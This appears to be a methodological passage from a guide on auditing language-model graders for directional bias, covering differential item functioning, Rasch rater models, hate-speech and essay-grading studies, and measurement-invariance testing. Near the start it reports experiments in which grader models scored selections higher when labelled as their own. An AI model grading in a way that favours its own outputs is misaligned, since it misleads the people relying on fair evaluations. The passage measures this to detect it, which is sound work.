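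With these controls, the average self-preference across the ten graders was 0.18 points, the same as in the raw scores. It fell to 0.003 points (interval −0.05 to 0.06) only after the researchers also excluded two models that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. Excluding them is defensible because a grader that scores everything alike will seem to favour its own work if the rest of the panel gives that work low scores.

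When the researchers instead kept all ten models and let self-preference differ between them, the average was still 0.18 but no longer significant, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44. Self-preference varied widely between graders, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The study therefore shows that a large raw gap, such as Kimi K2.6's, can reflect better work, but it is weak evidence that no model favours its own work.

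In a second experiment, the researchers told each grader that a selection was either its own or another language model's, whether or not that was true. Graders scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as their own, and all ten showed a difference in this direction. The true source made almost no difference (0.02 points), partly because the researchers had paired selections that the same grader had scored alike in the first experiment. The label effect does not depend on that pairing, since each selection appeared with both labels. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the direction of a label's effect can depend on the criterion.

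### Language models as examinees

Some papers that combine DIF with language models test something other than a grader. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) looked for exam questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots. They gave six chatbots a chemistry test and the quantitative part of a university entrance exam, 20 times each, and compared the answers with those of 931 and over 4,800 people, respectively.

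| | Zeinfeld and colleagues | Audit of a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Examinee | Person or chatbot | Graded text |
| Groups | People and chatbots | Left- and right-leaning texts |
| Item | Exam question | Grader's verdict or criterion score |
| Matching variable | Correct answers to the other questions | Independent measure of text quality |
| Meaning of DIF | The question suits one group better | The grader favours one side |

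In that study, answers are marked against an answer key, so the DIF results don't measure bias in the marking, which is what an auditor needs to check.

In the study, logistic regression flagged ten questions on each of the two exams. Mantel-Haenszel flagged the same 20, but always in the opposite direction. On one chemistry question, chatbots answered correctly 98 per cent of the time and students 48 per cent, yet Mantel-Haenszel indicated a disadvantage for chatbots. The two groups had similar overall results, so a difference in ability cannot easily explain this. The most likely explanation is that the groups were reversed in the Mantel-Haenszel analysis, although the researchers treated the disagreement as a sign of statistical noise.

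To measure false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times and repeated both analyses. They concluded that Mantel-Haenszel was much noisier than logistic regression. On the entrance exam, Mantel-Haenszel raised false alarms in about 3 per cent of tests and logistic regression raised none. On the chemistry test, however, both methods raised them in about 3 per cent. Logistic regression's false alarms were mostly on three questions that barely correlated with the rest of the test. For a grader, this suggests caution about matching on the other criteria when they barely correlate with the one being tested.

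A placebo test of this kind cannot reveal false DIF from measurement error, because random samples of the same people have the same average ability. An auditor needs placebo groups that differ in quality but not in politics, such as left-leaning arguments from a strong model and from a weak one. If "bias" appears between these groups, either the matching variable is too noisy or the grader is reacting to the writer's style.

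### Agreement by target group

Evaluators sometimes look for bias by checking whether a grader agrees with people equally well for every target. Alali and colleagues report how well OLMo 2 32B's scores agreed with experts' scores, separately for each group that the hateful posts attacked. For coherence, agreement ranged from 0.08 for replies about women to 0.18 for a combined category of smaller groups. They caution that such differences are not evidence of systematic bias.

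One reason is that agreement doesn't measure the direction of errors. A grader can match the experts equally often for two groups but, when it disagrees, score one group too high and the other too low, as with the equal but opposite sentencing errors in Hu and colleagues' hypothetical case.

Agreement can also differ between groups when there is no bias. The study used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and therefore depends on how varied the experts' verdicts are. A grader that misjudges 10 per cent of good replies and 10 per cent of bad ones in every group treats the groups alike, but its kappa is 0.80 for a group where half the replies are good and 0.59 for a group where 90 per cent are good.

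In an extreme case, four of the 12 models gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations of prompt and criterion. Their agreement with the experts was zero. A grader that gives every reply the same score is useless, but it still satisfies measurement invariance because it cannot favour any group.

The study's comparisons between pairs of replies cannot reveal bias between groups either, because both replies in a pair always concerned the same group. To test for this bias, an auditor could regress the model's individual score for each reply on the target group, the experts' score and the interaction between the two. The group term would show whether the model gave different scores to replies that the experts rated equally.

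## Modelling the grader as a rater with its own severity

A DIF test examines one grader and one verdict or criterion at a time. When several graders score several criteria, an auditor can instead fit a rater model, which estimates the level of each text, the difficulty of each criterion and the severity of each grader on one scale. The auditor then adds a term for how each grader's severity differs between sides.

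### The many-facet Rasch model

The most common rater model is the many-facet Rasch model. For text n, criterion i, grader j and score k, it is

ln[P(Y = k) / P(Y = k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left-hand side compares two neighbouring scores. It is the log of the odds that the grader gives the higher one. The right-hand side has four terms, all in log-odds units, or logits:

- θ_n is the level of the text. A better argument has higher odds of the higher score.
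- δ_i is the difficulty of the criterion. High scores may be harder to get for evidence than for clarity.
- α_j is the severity of the grader.
- τ_k is the threshold for score k, which allows some steps on the scale to be harder than others.

In an illustrative case, an argument has a level of 2.0, the evidence criterion has a difficulty of 0.3, the grader has a severity of 0.5, and the threshold for a score of 7 is 1.2. The log-odds of a 7 rather than a 6 are 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 1.2 = 0, so the odds are 1 and the two scores are equally likely. If the grader were half a logit stricter, the odds would fall to 0.61, and it would give a 7 in 38 per cent of the cases where it gives either a 6 or a 7.

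### The term for directional bias

To test for bias, the auditor subtracts one more term:

ln[P(Y = k) / P(Y = k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − β_jm

Here m is the text's target or valence, and β_jm is the extra severity of grader j towards it. Since α_j covers the grader's general strictness, the β terms are departures from that level and average roughly zero for each grader. With two sides, the difference between the grader's two β terms estimates its directional bias.

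Suppose β is −0.2 for left-leaning arguments and 0.2 for right-leaning ones. For the argument above, the log-odds of a 7 over a 6 become 0.2 if it leans left and −0.2 if it leans right. The odds for the right-leaning version are therefore exp(−0.4) = 0.67 times those for the left-leaning one. Among such arguments that score a 6 or a 7, 55 per cent of the left-leaning ones and 45 per cent of the right-leaning ones get a 7.

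Evaluators will usually want the bias in points. In this model, the average score rises with the log-odds at a rate equal to the variance of the scores for texts of that level. A bias of 0.4 logits therefore changes the average score by about 0.4 points if those scores have a standard deviation of 1, but by only about 0.2 points if it is 0.7, so two graders with the same coefficient can take off different numbers of points.

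The auditor can also fit the grader's severity separately on each side's texts and subtract one estimate from the other, instead of adding β. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) call this method separated measurements in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*. They also estimate a single interaction for a whole class of raters, and an auditor could do the same to compare all graders from one provider with the rest.

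### Nine language models and hateful comments

Sachdeva and Boudol used the bias term to study graders of hateful comments. Their data came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people had rated about 50,000 social media comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. The analysis had three steps:

1. Fit the model to the human ratings alone, which gives a level for each comment and a difficulty for each question.
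2. Fix those values and fit the model to the language models' answers, so that only the graders' severities and the thresholds can change.
3. Add a β term for each grader and target group.

A higher score in this study means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater is reluctant to call a comment hateful. All nine graders were less severe than the median human rater, and GPT-5.4 came closest. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52) and so closer to the human raters.

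The β terms varied by target group.

| Comments about | Graders' threshold for hatefulness | Could an error in the human scores explain the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Lower for all nine | Yes |
| Jewish people | Lower for most | Partly |
| Gay people | Higher for most | Partly |
| Black people | Higher for most of the more capable models, lower for the less capable ones | No |

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the largest numbers of significant terms. Chance cannot explain why 82 of the 126 terms were significant, since it would produce only about 13 even at the 10 per cent level, the loosest the study marks.

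The study reports exp(β), so a ratio above 1 means a higher threshold and lower odds of calling a comment hateful. The thresholds are relative to each grader's general severity, which was below the human median in all nine cases. A grader can therefore be more reluctant to flag comments about gay people than other comments, and still flag them more readily than the median person.

The researchers also reversed the order of the ten questions in the prompt and compared each grader's severity before and after. Severity changed significantly for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds ratio was 1.84, so an answer that had an even chance of getting the higher of two scores would have a 35 per cent chance after the reversal. Changing the prompt can thus affect severity sizeably, so the auditor should use the same prompt for both sides.

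### Disordered score categories

A question with five possible answers has four thresholds, and each should be higher than the one before. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to the language models' answers alone, the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were in no consistent order. If two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the answer between them is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment.

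Yet the nine models agreed well with one another on most questions. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.758 for violence. Graders can agree closely by giving the same extreme answers to the same comments while hardly using the answers in between.

The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring answers until the thresholds are in order. The corpus's genocide question had already been reduced to two answers because people had not used the original five consistently either. If a grader of policy arguments often gives a 6 or an 8 but rarely a 7, the auditor should merge the 7s with the 6s or the 8s before fitting the model.

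### Is the bias in the graders or in the human scores?

The comments' levels come from human ratings, so every β term depends on those ratings. Roughly,

estimated shift = grader's shift − shift shared by the human raters

Suppose the human raters' threshold for comments about Muslims was 0.3 logits too high. The comments' levels would then be 0.3 too low, and a grader with no bias would have an estimated shift of −0.3, or an odds ratio of 0.74.

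The agreement of all nine graders on comments about Muslims does not prove that they are biased, because their shifts all depend on the same human scores, and an error in those scores would move all nine in the same direction. Such an error cannot make the graders differ from one another, so their split over comments about Black people is better evidence that at least some of them are biased, although it does not show which ones.

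There is good evidence that human raters respond to the target too. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) analysed 135,556 labels from the same corpus. For each annotator trait and each target, it compared annotators with the trait to everyone else who had labelled the same posts. The two groups' labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations after a Holm correction at the 10 per cent level, though most differences were mild.

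Using the Rasch model on this corpus, Sachdeva and colleagues found that annotators tended to rate comments about their own racial group as more hateful. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) found a link between annotators' stereotypes and their labels in a different set of posts. They asked 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to label posts about eight groups, and fitted a separate Rasch model for each group. People were readier to label a post as hate speech if they considered the target group competent, with a difference of about half a logit between the two ends of an eight-point competence scale.

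None of these studies shows whether the human average is too high or too low for a given target. Giorgi and colleagues report that annotators were especially sensitive to hate based on sexual orientation, which would make an unbiased grader look reluctant to rate comments about gay people as hateful. But their method only compares annotators with one another, so it cannot show whether annotators as a whole overreact. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because there is no agreed correct answer to compare the ratings with.

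The make-up of the panel could still account for some of the graders' apparent readiness to flag comments about Muslims, but nobody has measured how much. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports that the corpus has only about four annotators per comment, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. If the own-group effect found for race also holds for religion, a panel with few Muslims would give comments about Muslims lower scores than a balanced panel would.

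An auditor of political texts can test this by estimating the texts' levels twice, once from left-leaning raters and once from right-leaning ones. If, for example, the grader's extra severity towards right-leaning arguments is 0.2 logits with the first set of levels and 0.6 with the second, the grader is harsher on the right than either group of raters. If the two estimates are −0.2 and 0.4, the grader is more lenient on the right than the left-leaning raters but harsher than the right-leaning ones, and the auditor has no clear case for bias. Language models told to imitate each kind of rater cannot replace the human raters. In Giorgi and colleagues' study, such models' biases had almost no correlation (−0.1) with those of the people they were imitating.

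### A pre-registered audit of essay graders

The hate-speech study covered only one task. *LLM Judges as Raters* shows how much severity can vary between tasks and between versions of a model. In that study, 12 language models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English school essays. The hypotheses were set before the data were collected.

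On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient grader, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. All 12 graders' marks correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations could not have revealed this 219-point spread. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the most severe grader was 15 to 33 per cent of the score range, whereas two trained people differed by about 1 per cent.

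Severity also depended on the rubric. When the graders gave the same Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. A severity estimate from one rubric may therefore not hold for another.

Severity differed significantly between the older and newer model in all five comparisons. The newer version was stricter in some comparisons and more lenient in others.

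| Change of version | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A change of 133 points is 13 per cent of the scale, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. An update during an audit could create a false bias of that size if the auditor had not shuffled the texts. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes with at least 86 per cent power, but the smallest change needed about 100 essays.

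Two of the study's hypotheses failed. Correcting for severity did not reorder the ranking of graders by agreement with human marks more than chance would, although the author had expected severity to distort that ranking. The test could only have detected fairly large reversals. Agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons, although the author had expected updates to change severity and leave agreement intact. A drop in agreement can therefore reveal an update, but it does not show whether the grader became stricter or more lenient.

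Neither essay collection records the writers' demographics, so the audit could not test whether the graders favoured any group of writers. Its findings on halo and compressed scores are directly relevant to estimates of bias.

### Halo and overconfident estimates

Halo is the tendency of a rater's general impression to pull the scores on separate criteria together. The audit measured it as the correlation between a grader's scores on different criteria after removing what the statistical model predicts. The average correlation was 0.26. When graders and people scored the same essays on the same criteria, no grader showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. An initial comparison had suggested that graders showed more halo than trained people, but it used scores from different essays and rubrics. In a test of six cheaper models, asking for each criterion in a separate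 call roughly halved the halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

Halo matters because the Rasch model assumes that the criterion scores are independent given its parameters. With four criteria and a residual correlation of 0.26 between each pair, the variance of their average is 1 + 3 × 0.26 = 1.78 times what the model assumes, so the true standard error of a bias estimate is about a third larger than the reported one.

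The hate-speech study has the same weakness. One of its tests for a single grader and target group has 7,959 degrees of freedom, but each grader saw only 5,990 comments, so the tests must treat the ten answers about each comment as separate observations. If a grader scores a comment as more hateful than people did, the difference is likely to appear in all ten answers. The standard errors are therefore probably too small, and some of the 82 significant terms may not be reliable.

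The overall finding holds despite this problem. The joint test of all the terms gave a chi-squared statistic of 2,723 with 135 degrees of freedom, and the threshold for significance is about 163. Even if the ten answers carried no more information than one, dividing the statistic by ten would leave 272, which is still above the threshold.

### Graders that compress the scale

The audit also found that some graders compress the scale, scoring strong essays too low relative to weak ones. Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern, so the author sorted the English essays by one human rater's marks and compared the graders with the other rater. Compression was clear on two of the four essay sets, absent on another, and reversed on the last, a set of long narratives.

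The standard Rasch model cannot represent compression. As *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* points out, it assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that all items separate strong from weak work equally well. If the two sides' texts differ in average quality, these assumptions can make an unbiased grader look biased. Suppose left-leaning arguments are 1 logit better on average, but the grader's log-odds rise by only 0.7 for each logit of quality. The model predicts a gap of 1 logit between the sides, but the observed gap is 0.7, so the difference of about 0.3 logits appears as bias against the left. A grader that stretches the scale would instead seem to favour the better side.

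The same could happen in the hate-speech study if comments about some groups are more hateful on average. Generalised versions of the model avoid the problem by estimating a separate slope for each rater. A placebo comparison of strong and weak texts from the same side can also reveal a wrong slope.

### Prompt variants as items

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a different model to study one grader at a time. The researchers made three variants of each grading prompt, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They treated the original and the variants as four items of a test. Their graded response model is

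P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_p(θ − b_pk)))

Here b_pk is the level at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring at least k under prompt p, and a_p is how sharply that prompt separates better texts from worse ones. Unlike the Rasch model, this model lets a_p differ between prompts. The researchers fixed the scale by assuming that text levels follow a standard normal distribution.

Seven language models were tested against two requirements. The spread of text levels within each score had to vary by no more than 10 per cent between prompts, and at least 70 per cent of the variance in estimated levels had to reflect real differences between texts rather than estimation error. No model met both requirements on every criterion. For summaries, GPT-4o met them on relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but not coherence. Adding detailed definitions of the criteria generally made the results more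 stable across prompts.

This model is useful for choosing a stable prompt before an audit, but a stable grader can still be biased. The text levels are estimated from the grader's own scores, so if the grader takes half a point off right-leaning arguments under all four prompts, the model estimates lower levels for those arguments. A DIF test across the prompts could detect a bias only if it changes with the wording.

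### When a rater model is worth its cost

When every grader scores every matched pair on every criterion, the average difference within pairs should be the main estimate, because it measures the same bias as the β terms in points and with fewer assumptions. A rater model is worth the extra work when the texts are unpaired and different raters have scored different texts, or when the auditor wants to compare many graders and targets on one scale.

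The best design is fully crossed, with every grader scoring every text on every criterion. This is rarely possible with people but cheap with language models. The essay audit's 110,571 calls cost about $460. If human raters each see only some of the texts, their assignments must overlap across the two sides. If raters see only arguments from their own side, the statistical model cannot separate strict raters from weak arguments.

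The auditor should then check how well the model fits. A residual is the difference between an actual score and the score the model expects. The infit statistic divides the sum of a grader's squared residuals by the sum the model predicts, so it should be close to 1. A much higher value means the grader is erratic, and a much lower one means its scores are too predictable, often because of halo. In the essay audit, infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. The audit therefore used the model only as a description and checked the graders' order of severity against their plain average scores, which gave the same order.

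Good overall fit can hide problems with particular texts or criteria. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted the Rasch model separately to ratings of the same 1,600 summaries by 8 people and 17 language models. Both fits looked sound overall, but the sizes of the two groups' residuals correlated at only 0.145. For factual consistency, 75 per cent of the summaries had large residuals among the language models, compared with 51 per cent among the people. An auditor should therefore calculate fit separately for each side and criterion. A higher infit for right-leaning arguments would mean that the grader is less predictable on that side, even if its average scores there are fair.

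Sachdeva and Boudol used the commercial program Facets, which can fix text levels and item difficulties at values from an earlier fit. The essay audit used TAM, a free R package. The study of prompt variants used PyMC, a free Python library that can fit models with a separate slope for each grader.

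## Testing invariance across the criteria of a rubric

The rater models above assume that each criterion is equally difficult for both sides. A grader would violate this assumption if, for instance, it marked right-leaning texts down only on civility. Multigroup confirmatory factor analysis tests for this kind of bias. It treats the rubric's criteria as imperfect measures of one underlying quality, estimates how each criterion relates to that quality on each side, and checks whether the relationships are the same.

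### The factor model

Suppose the evaluator of policy arguments adds civility to the rubric's four criteria. For criterion j and a text from side g, the model is

x = ν_jg + λ_jg η + ε

- x is the text's score on the criterion.
- η (eta) is the text's underlying quality, which factor analysts call the factor.
- λ (lambda), the loading, is the number of points by which the score rises when quality rises by one unit.
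- ν (nu), the intercept, is the expected score of a text with η = 0.
- ε (epsilon), the error, is everything else that affects the score. It averages zero.

Quality has no natural unit, so the auditor sets its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 for left-leaning texts. A side's average score on a criterion is then ν + λα, where α is the side's average quality. With this formula, the auditor can distinguish a difference in quality from a bias on one criterion, as in the following illustrative results.

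| Criterion | Loading | Left mean | Right mean | Gap | Gap due to quality | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.8 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Evidence | 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logic | 1.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Treatment of objections | 1.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Civility | 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each of the first four gaps is half the size of its loading, as we would expect if the right-leaning texts were half a standard deviation weaker. The civility gap should then be 0.3 points, but it is 0.7. At equal quality, civility therefore averages 6.0 for left-leaning texts and 5.6 for right-leaning ones. Because the overall score is the mean of the five criteria, this 0.4-point difference lowers the overall score of right-leaning texts by only 0.08 points, and an auditor who looked only at that score could easily miss it.

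### Four levels of invariance

Auditors test invariance in steps, each adding a restriction to the one before. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) sets out which comparisons each level of invariance allows.

| Level | What must be equal on both sides | What failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria measure the factor | All comparisons |
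| Metric | Loadings (λ) | Comparing average quality, or how strongly quality relates to something else |
| Scalar | Intercepts (ν) | Comparing average quality |
| Strict | Error variances | Neither of these |

Configural invariance fails if, for example, all five scores rise and fall together for left-leaning texts, but civility is unrelated to the rest for right-leaning ones. The overall score would then measure something different on each side. The auditor tests for this by checking that the factor model fits both sides adequately and that the standardised loadings are at least 0.3 to 0.4.

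A metric failure, also called non-uniform DIF, means the grader rewards improvement more on one side. If the loading for evidence is 1.0 for left-leaning arguments and 0.6 for right-leaning ones, two arguments of quality 0 can get the same score, but if both are two units better, the right-leaning one scores 0.8 points lower. A metric failure also prevents the auditor from comparing relationships across sides, such as how much quality rises with length.

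A scalar failure is uniform DIF, like the 0.4 points for civility. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* (Saban, Bryant and colleagues, 2010) compared 314 American veterans on dialysis with 3,300 other dialysis patients. The questionnaire's general health section reached partial strict invariance, but its section on kidney disease reached only the metric level, below scalar. A difference between the two groups' average scores on that section could therefore reflect how veterans interpret the questions.

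A failure of strict invariance means that the grader's scores are more erratic for one side, as with the grader in the first section whose scores scattered three times as widely for right-leaning texts. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip this test because average scores remain comparable without it. An auditor should include it if the evaluation uses a cutoff, because unequal scatter matters there.

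Even strict invariance does not make two texts with the same total equally good. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that with equal loadings and intercepts, the expected difference in quality between a right-leaning and a left-leaning text with the same total is

κ(1 − ω_R) + (ω_R − ω_L)C

Here κ is the right's average quality minus the left's, ω is the share of the variance in a side's total scores that comes from the factor, and C is how far the total lies from the left's average, in units of quality. With κ = −0.5 and ω = 0.8 on both sides, the right-leaning of two texts with the same total is on average 0.1 standard deviations weaker. Sufficiency, the reversed requirement, would rule out this difference, but an audit for directional bias does not test it.

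### Judging whether the fit is worse

At each step, the auditor checks whether the new restriction makes the model fit noticeably worse. The traditional check is a chi-squared test of the difference in fit, but its result depends heavily on the number of texts. Suppose the errors in the civility example have a standard deviation of 1 on every criterion. With 200 texts per side, requiring equal intercepts would raise chi-squared by about 19, well above the threshold of 9.5. With 50 per side, it would rise by about 8, so the auditor would usually miss the bias. With 5,000 per side, even a gap of 0.1 points would raise chi-squared by about 27.

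Researchers therefore also use fit indices, which depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the criteria are unrelated (1 is a perfect fit). The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) measures the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies. *Factor Structure and Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Demand Control Support Model* lists the usual signs that invariance has failed: CFI falls by at least 0.010, and either RMSEA rises by at least 0.015 or SRMR rises by at least 0.030 (for loadings) or 0.010 (for intercepts).

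The cutoffs come largely from simulations by Cheung and Rensvold in 2002 and from *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007), which found SRMR more sensitive to unequal loadings than to unequal intercepts. Researchers disagree on the right values. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, by Meade, Johnson and Braddy, found that a change in CFI of 0.002 generally worked well as a cutoff, whereas *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* accepted a change of up to 0.02. In the civility example, a limit of 0.002 corresponds to a gap of about 0.11 points, 0.01 to about 0.25, and 0.02 to about 0.35.

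The same limit can also correspond to different-sized gaps in different rubrics. With 20 criteria instead of five and the same mix of loadings, the gap on one criterion would have to reach about 0.6 points before CFI fell by 0.01. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* reviews evidence that fixed cutoffs generalise poorly, and offers software that simulates cutoffs for the researcher's model and data. McNeish and Wolf (2024), in *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models*, note a similar problem with the common cutoffs for judging a single model's fit (CFI of at least 0.95 and RMSEA of at most 0.06).

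The choice of index may also affect how often researchers find invariance. Putnick and Bornstein (2016) found in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* that studies reporting these indices tended to reach higher levels of invariance.

For an audit, reporting the bias in points is more useful than reporting a fit index, because the auditor can compare the bias's 95 per cent interval with a margin fixed in advance. With 200 texts per side, that interval is about 0.2 to 0.6 for the estimated civility gap of 0.4.

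### Whole-number scores

The factor model treats scores as continuous, but graders usually give whole numbers. An ordinal version assumes that the grader's judgement is continuous and that thresholds determine which whole number it reports. Scalar invariance then requires equal thresholds on both sides. *Factor structure and longitudinal measurement invariance of the K6*, a study of a distress questionnaire with ordinal answers, goes from configural to strong (scalar) invariance without a separate metric step.

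A common guideline recommends the ordinal version for scales with fewer than five options. Robitzsch (2023), in *To Check or Not to Check?*, objects that this version usually makes the arbitrary assumption that the underlying judgements are normally distributed, whereas treating the steps between scores as equal at least has a clear meaning. *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data* reports that the usual cutoffs, which were derived from continuous data, often give wrong results with ordinal scores.

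The limits of the scale can also make invariance appear to fail when it holds. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) argue in *Against the Mainstream* that non-invariance is an arithmetic artefact of differences between group averages on scales with fixed ends. If left-leaning arguments average 9 out of 10 and right-leaning ones average 6, the better left-leaning arguments have little room to score higher, so the left's loadings will look smaller. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that ordinal factor models can deal with this problem.

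The continuous model is reasonable for a grader that uses most of a 10-point scale. If the grader gives nearly every text a 6, 7 or 8, the auditor should use the ordinal version and merge any score that occurs on only one side into an adjacent score. If the choice is unclear, the auditor can fit both models and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Partial invariance

If only civility fails, the auditor can let its intercept differ between the sides and keep the other four equal, which is called partial scalar invariance. The usual rule is that at least two criteria must have equal loadings and intercepts across the sides to compare average quality. Leitgöb and colleagues cite studies that found partial invariance insufficient, but also a later, detailed simulation that found it adequate under various conditions.

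*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) applies partial invariance to survey questions about political attitudes. It holds anchor questions equal across racial groups, lets thresholds differ for the questions that fail invariance, and compares the results with those of a model that assumes full invariance. An auditor can make the same comparison to see how much the apparent quality difference between the sides depends on the biased criterion.

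The auditor needs to justify which criteria to keep equal, because an unbiased anchor cannot be identified from the data alone. Software can suggest which parameter to free, but a search through many parameters will sometimes pick one by chance. To guard against this, the auditor can search in half of the texts and test the result in the other half.

Partial invariance corrects the auditor's estimate of quality but leaves the grader's scores unchanged. Right-leaning arguments in the example still lose 0.08 points overall, so the evaluator has to decide whether to drop the civility criterion, rewrite it or correct for its bias.

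### Matched pairs

The standard multigroup model assumes that the two groups are independent, but the texts in a matched pair share a topic and a template. If the template uses a weak statistic, both texts may get a low score for evidence, whatever their overall quality. The same problem arises when researchers give people the same questionnaire twice.

The auditor can account for the pairing by treating each pair as one observation. With five criteria, each pair has ten scores, five for each text. The model has one factor for the left-leaning text's quality and another for the right-leaning text's. The two factors can correlate, and so can the errors for the same criterion across the two texts. The auditor then tests whether loadings, intercepts and error variances are equal for the two texts. As with the average difference, ignoring the pairing usually makes the test less sensitive, and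 if some pairs are related to each other, the auditor needs clustered standard errors.

Pairs also let the auditor assume that average quality is equal on both sides, instead of estimating the difference from the criteria. If people have checked that the two members of each pair are equally civil, the average difference in their civility scores measures the bias on that criterion directly. The factor model is then mainly useful for finding unequal loadings.

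### When the criteria collapse into one

The test can locate a bias only if the grader scores the criteria somewhat separately. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng et al., 2025) presents evidence that graders may not do this. Four graders, all now several generations old, compared each model's responses with baseline responses on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. They judged correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93.

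These high correlations do not prove that the graders confused the criteria. The study compared models ranging from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose responses would be worse than GPT-4's on almost any criterion. Real differences this large would produce high correlations even with a perfect grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly argues that the study's reliability coefficients depend partly on the responses being scored, not only on the grader. In the essay audit described earlier, which removed differences between essays before measuring halo, the average correlation was only 0.26.

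If a grader's criteria do collapse, the invariance test becomes misleading. Suppose a grader takes 0.4 points off right-leaning texts for civility, and halo lowers their other four scores by 0.3 points each. The average bias across the five criteria is then 0.32 points, compared with 0.08 without halo. Because the other four scores fall together, the factor model attributes 0.3 points to lower quality and estimates a civility gap of only about 0.1 points instead of 0.4.

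Scoring each criterion in a separate call can reduce halo, but it also changes what the auditor is testing. When Feuer and colleagues did this, the ranking of models stayed largely the same, but the scores changed a lot. The auditor should therefore use separate calls for the main test only if the evaluation also uses them.

A grader's overall verdict may also have little to do with its criterion scores. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict the verdict from the five scores and their interactions. These left 26 per cent of the variance in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. This is partly because the instructions told graders to choose weights to suit each task. Even so, a grader could pass an invariance test on all five criteria and favour one side in its verdict. The evaluator can avoid this by calculating the overall score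 from the criterion scores with fixed weights. Otherwise, the auditor has to test the verdict separately.

### Is invariance necessary for comparing groups?

Most methodologists regard scalar invariance as a precondition for comparing group averages. They assume that the trait causes the scores. If two people with the same attitude towards immigration give different answers because they live in different countries, then a difference between the countries' averages partly reflects something other than attitude. Leitgöb and colleagues add that equal averages can also conceal a real difference.

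Robitzsch argues that invariance is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for valid measurement. It is not sufficient because an influence that affects every item alike leaves no trace in the test. The argument that it is not necessary has three parts:

1. Groups can really differ on particular items. Six questions about self-image may work differently for men and women because the questions cover several aspects of self-image, and the sexes differ more on some than on others.
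2. A violation means that a different selection of the six questions would give a different gap between men and women. This is harmless if the researcher only wants to compare them on these six.
3. Partial invariance effectively removes the failing items from the comparison, so it changes the question. Other ways of handling the failure rest on other assumptions, and the data cannot show which are right.

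*Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2023) defends the same position. Welzel and colleagues had argued separately that researchers could judge comparability by whether a measure relates to other things as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues reply that this check already assumes comparable measurement, and they give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues) likewise argues that results can match theory's predictions and still be biased.

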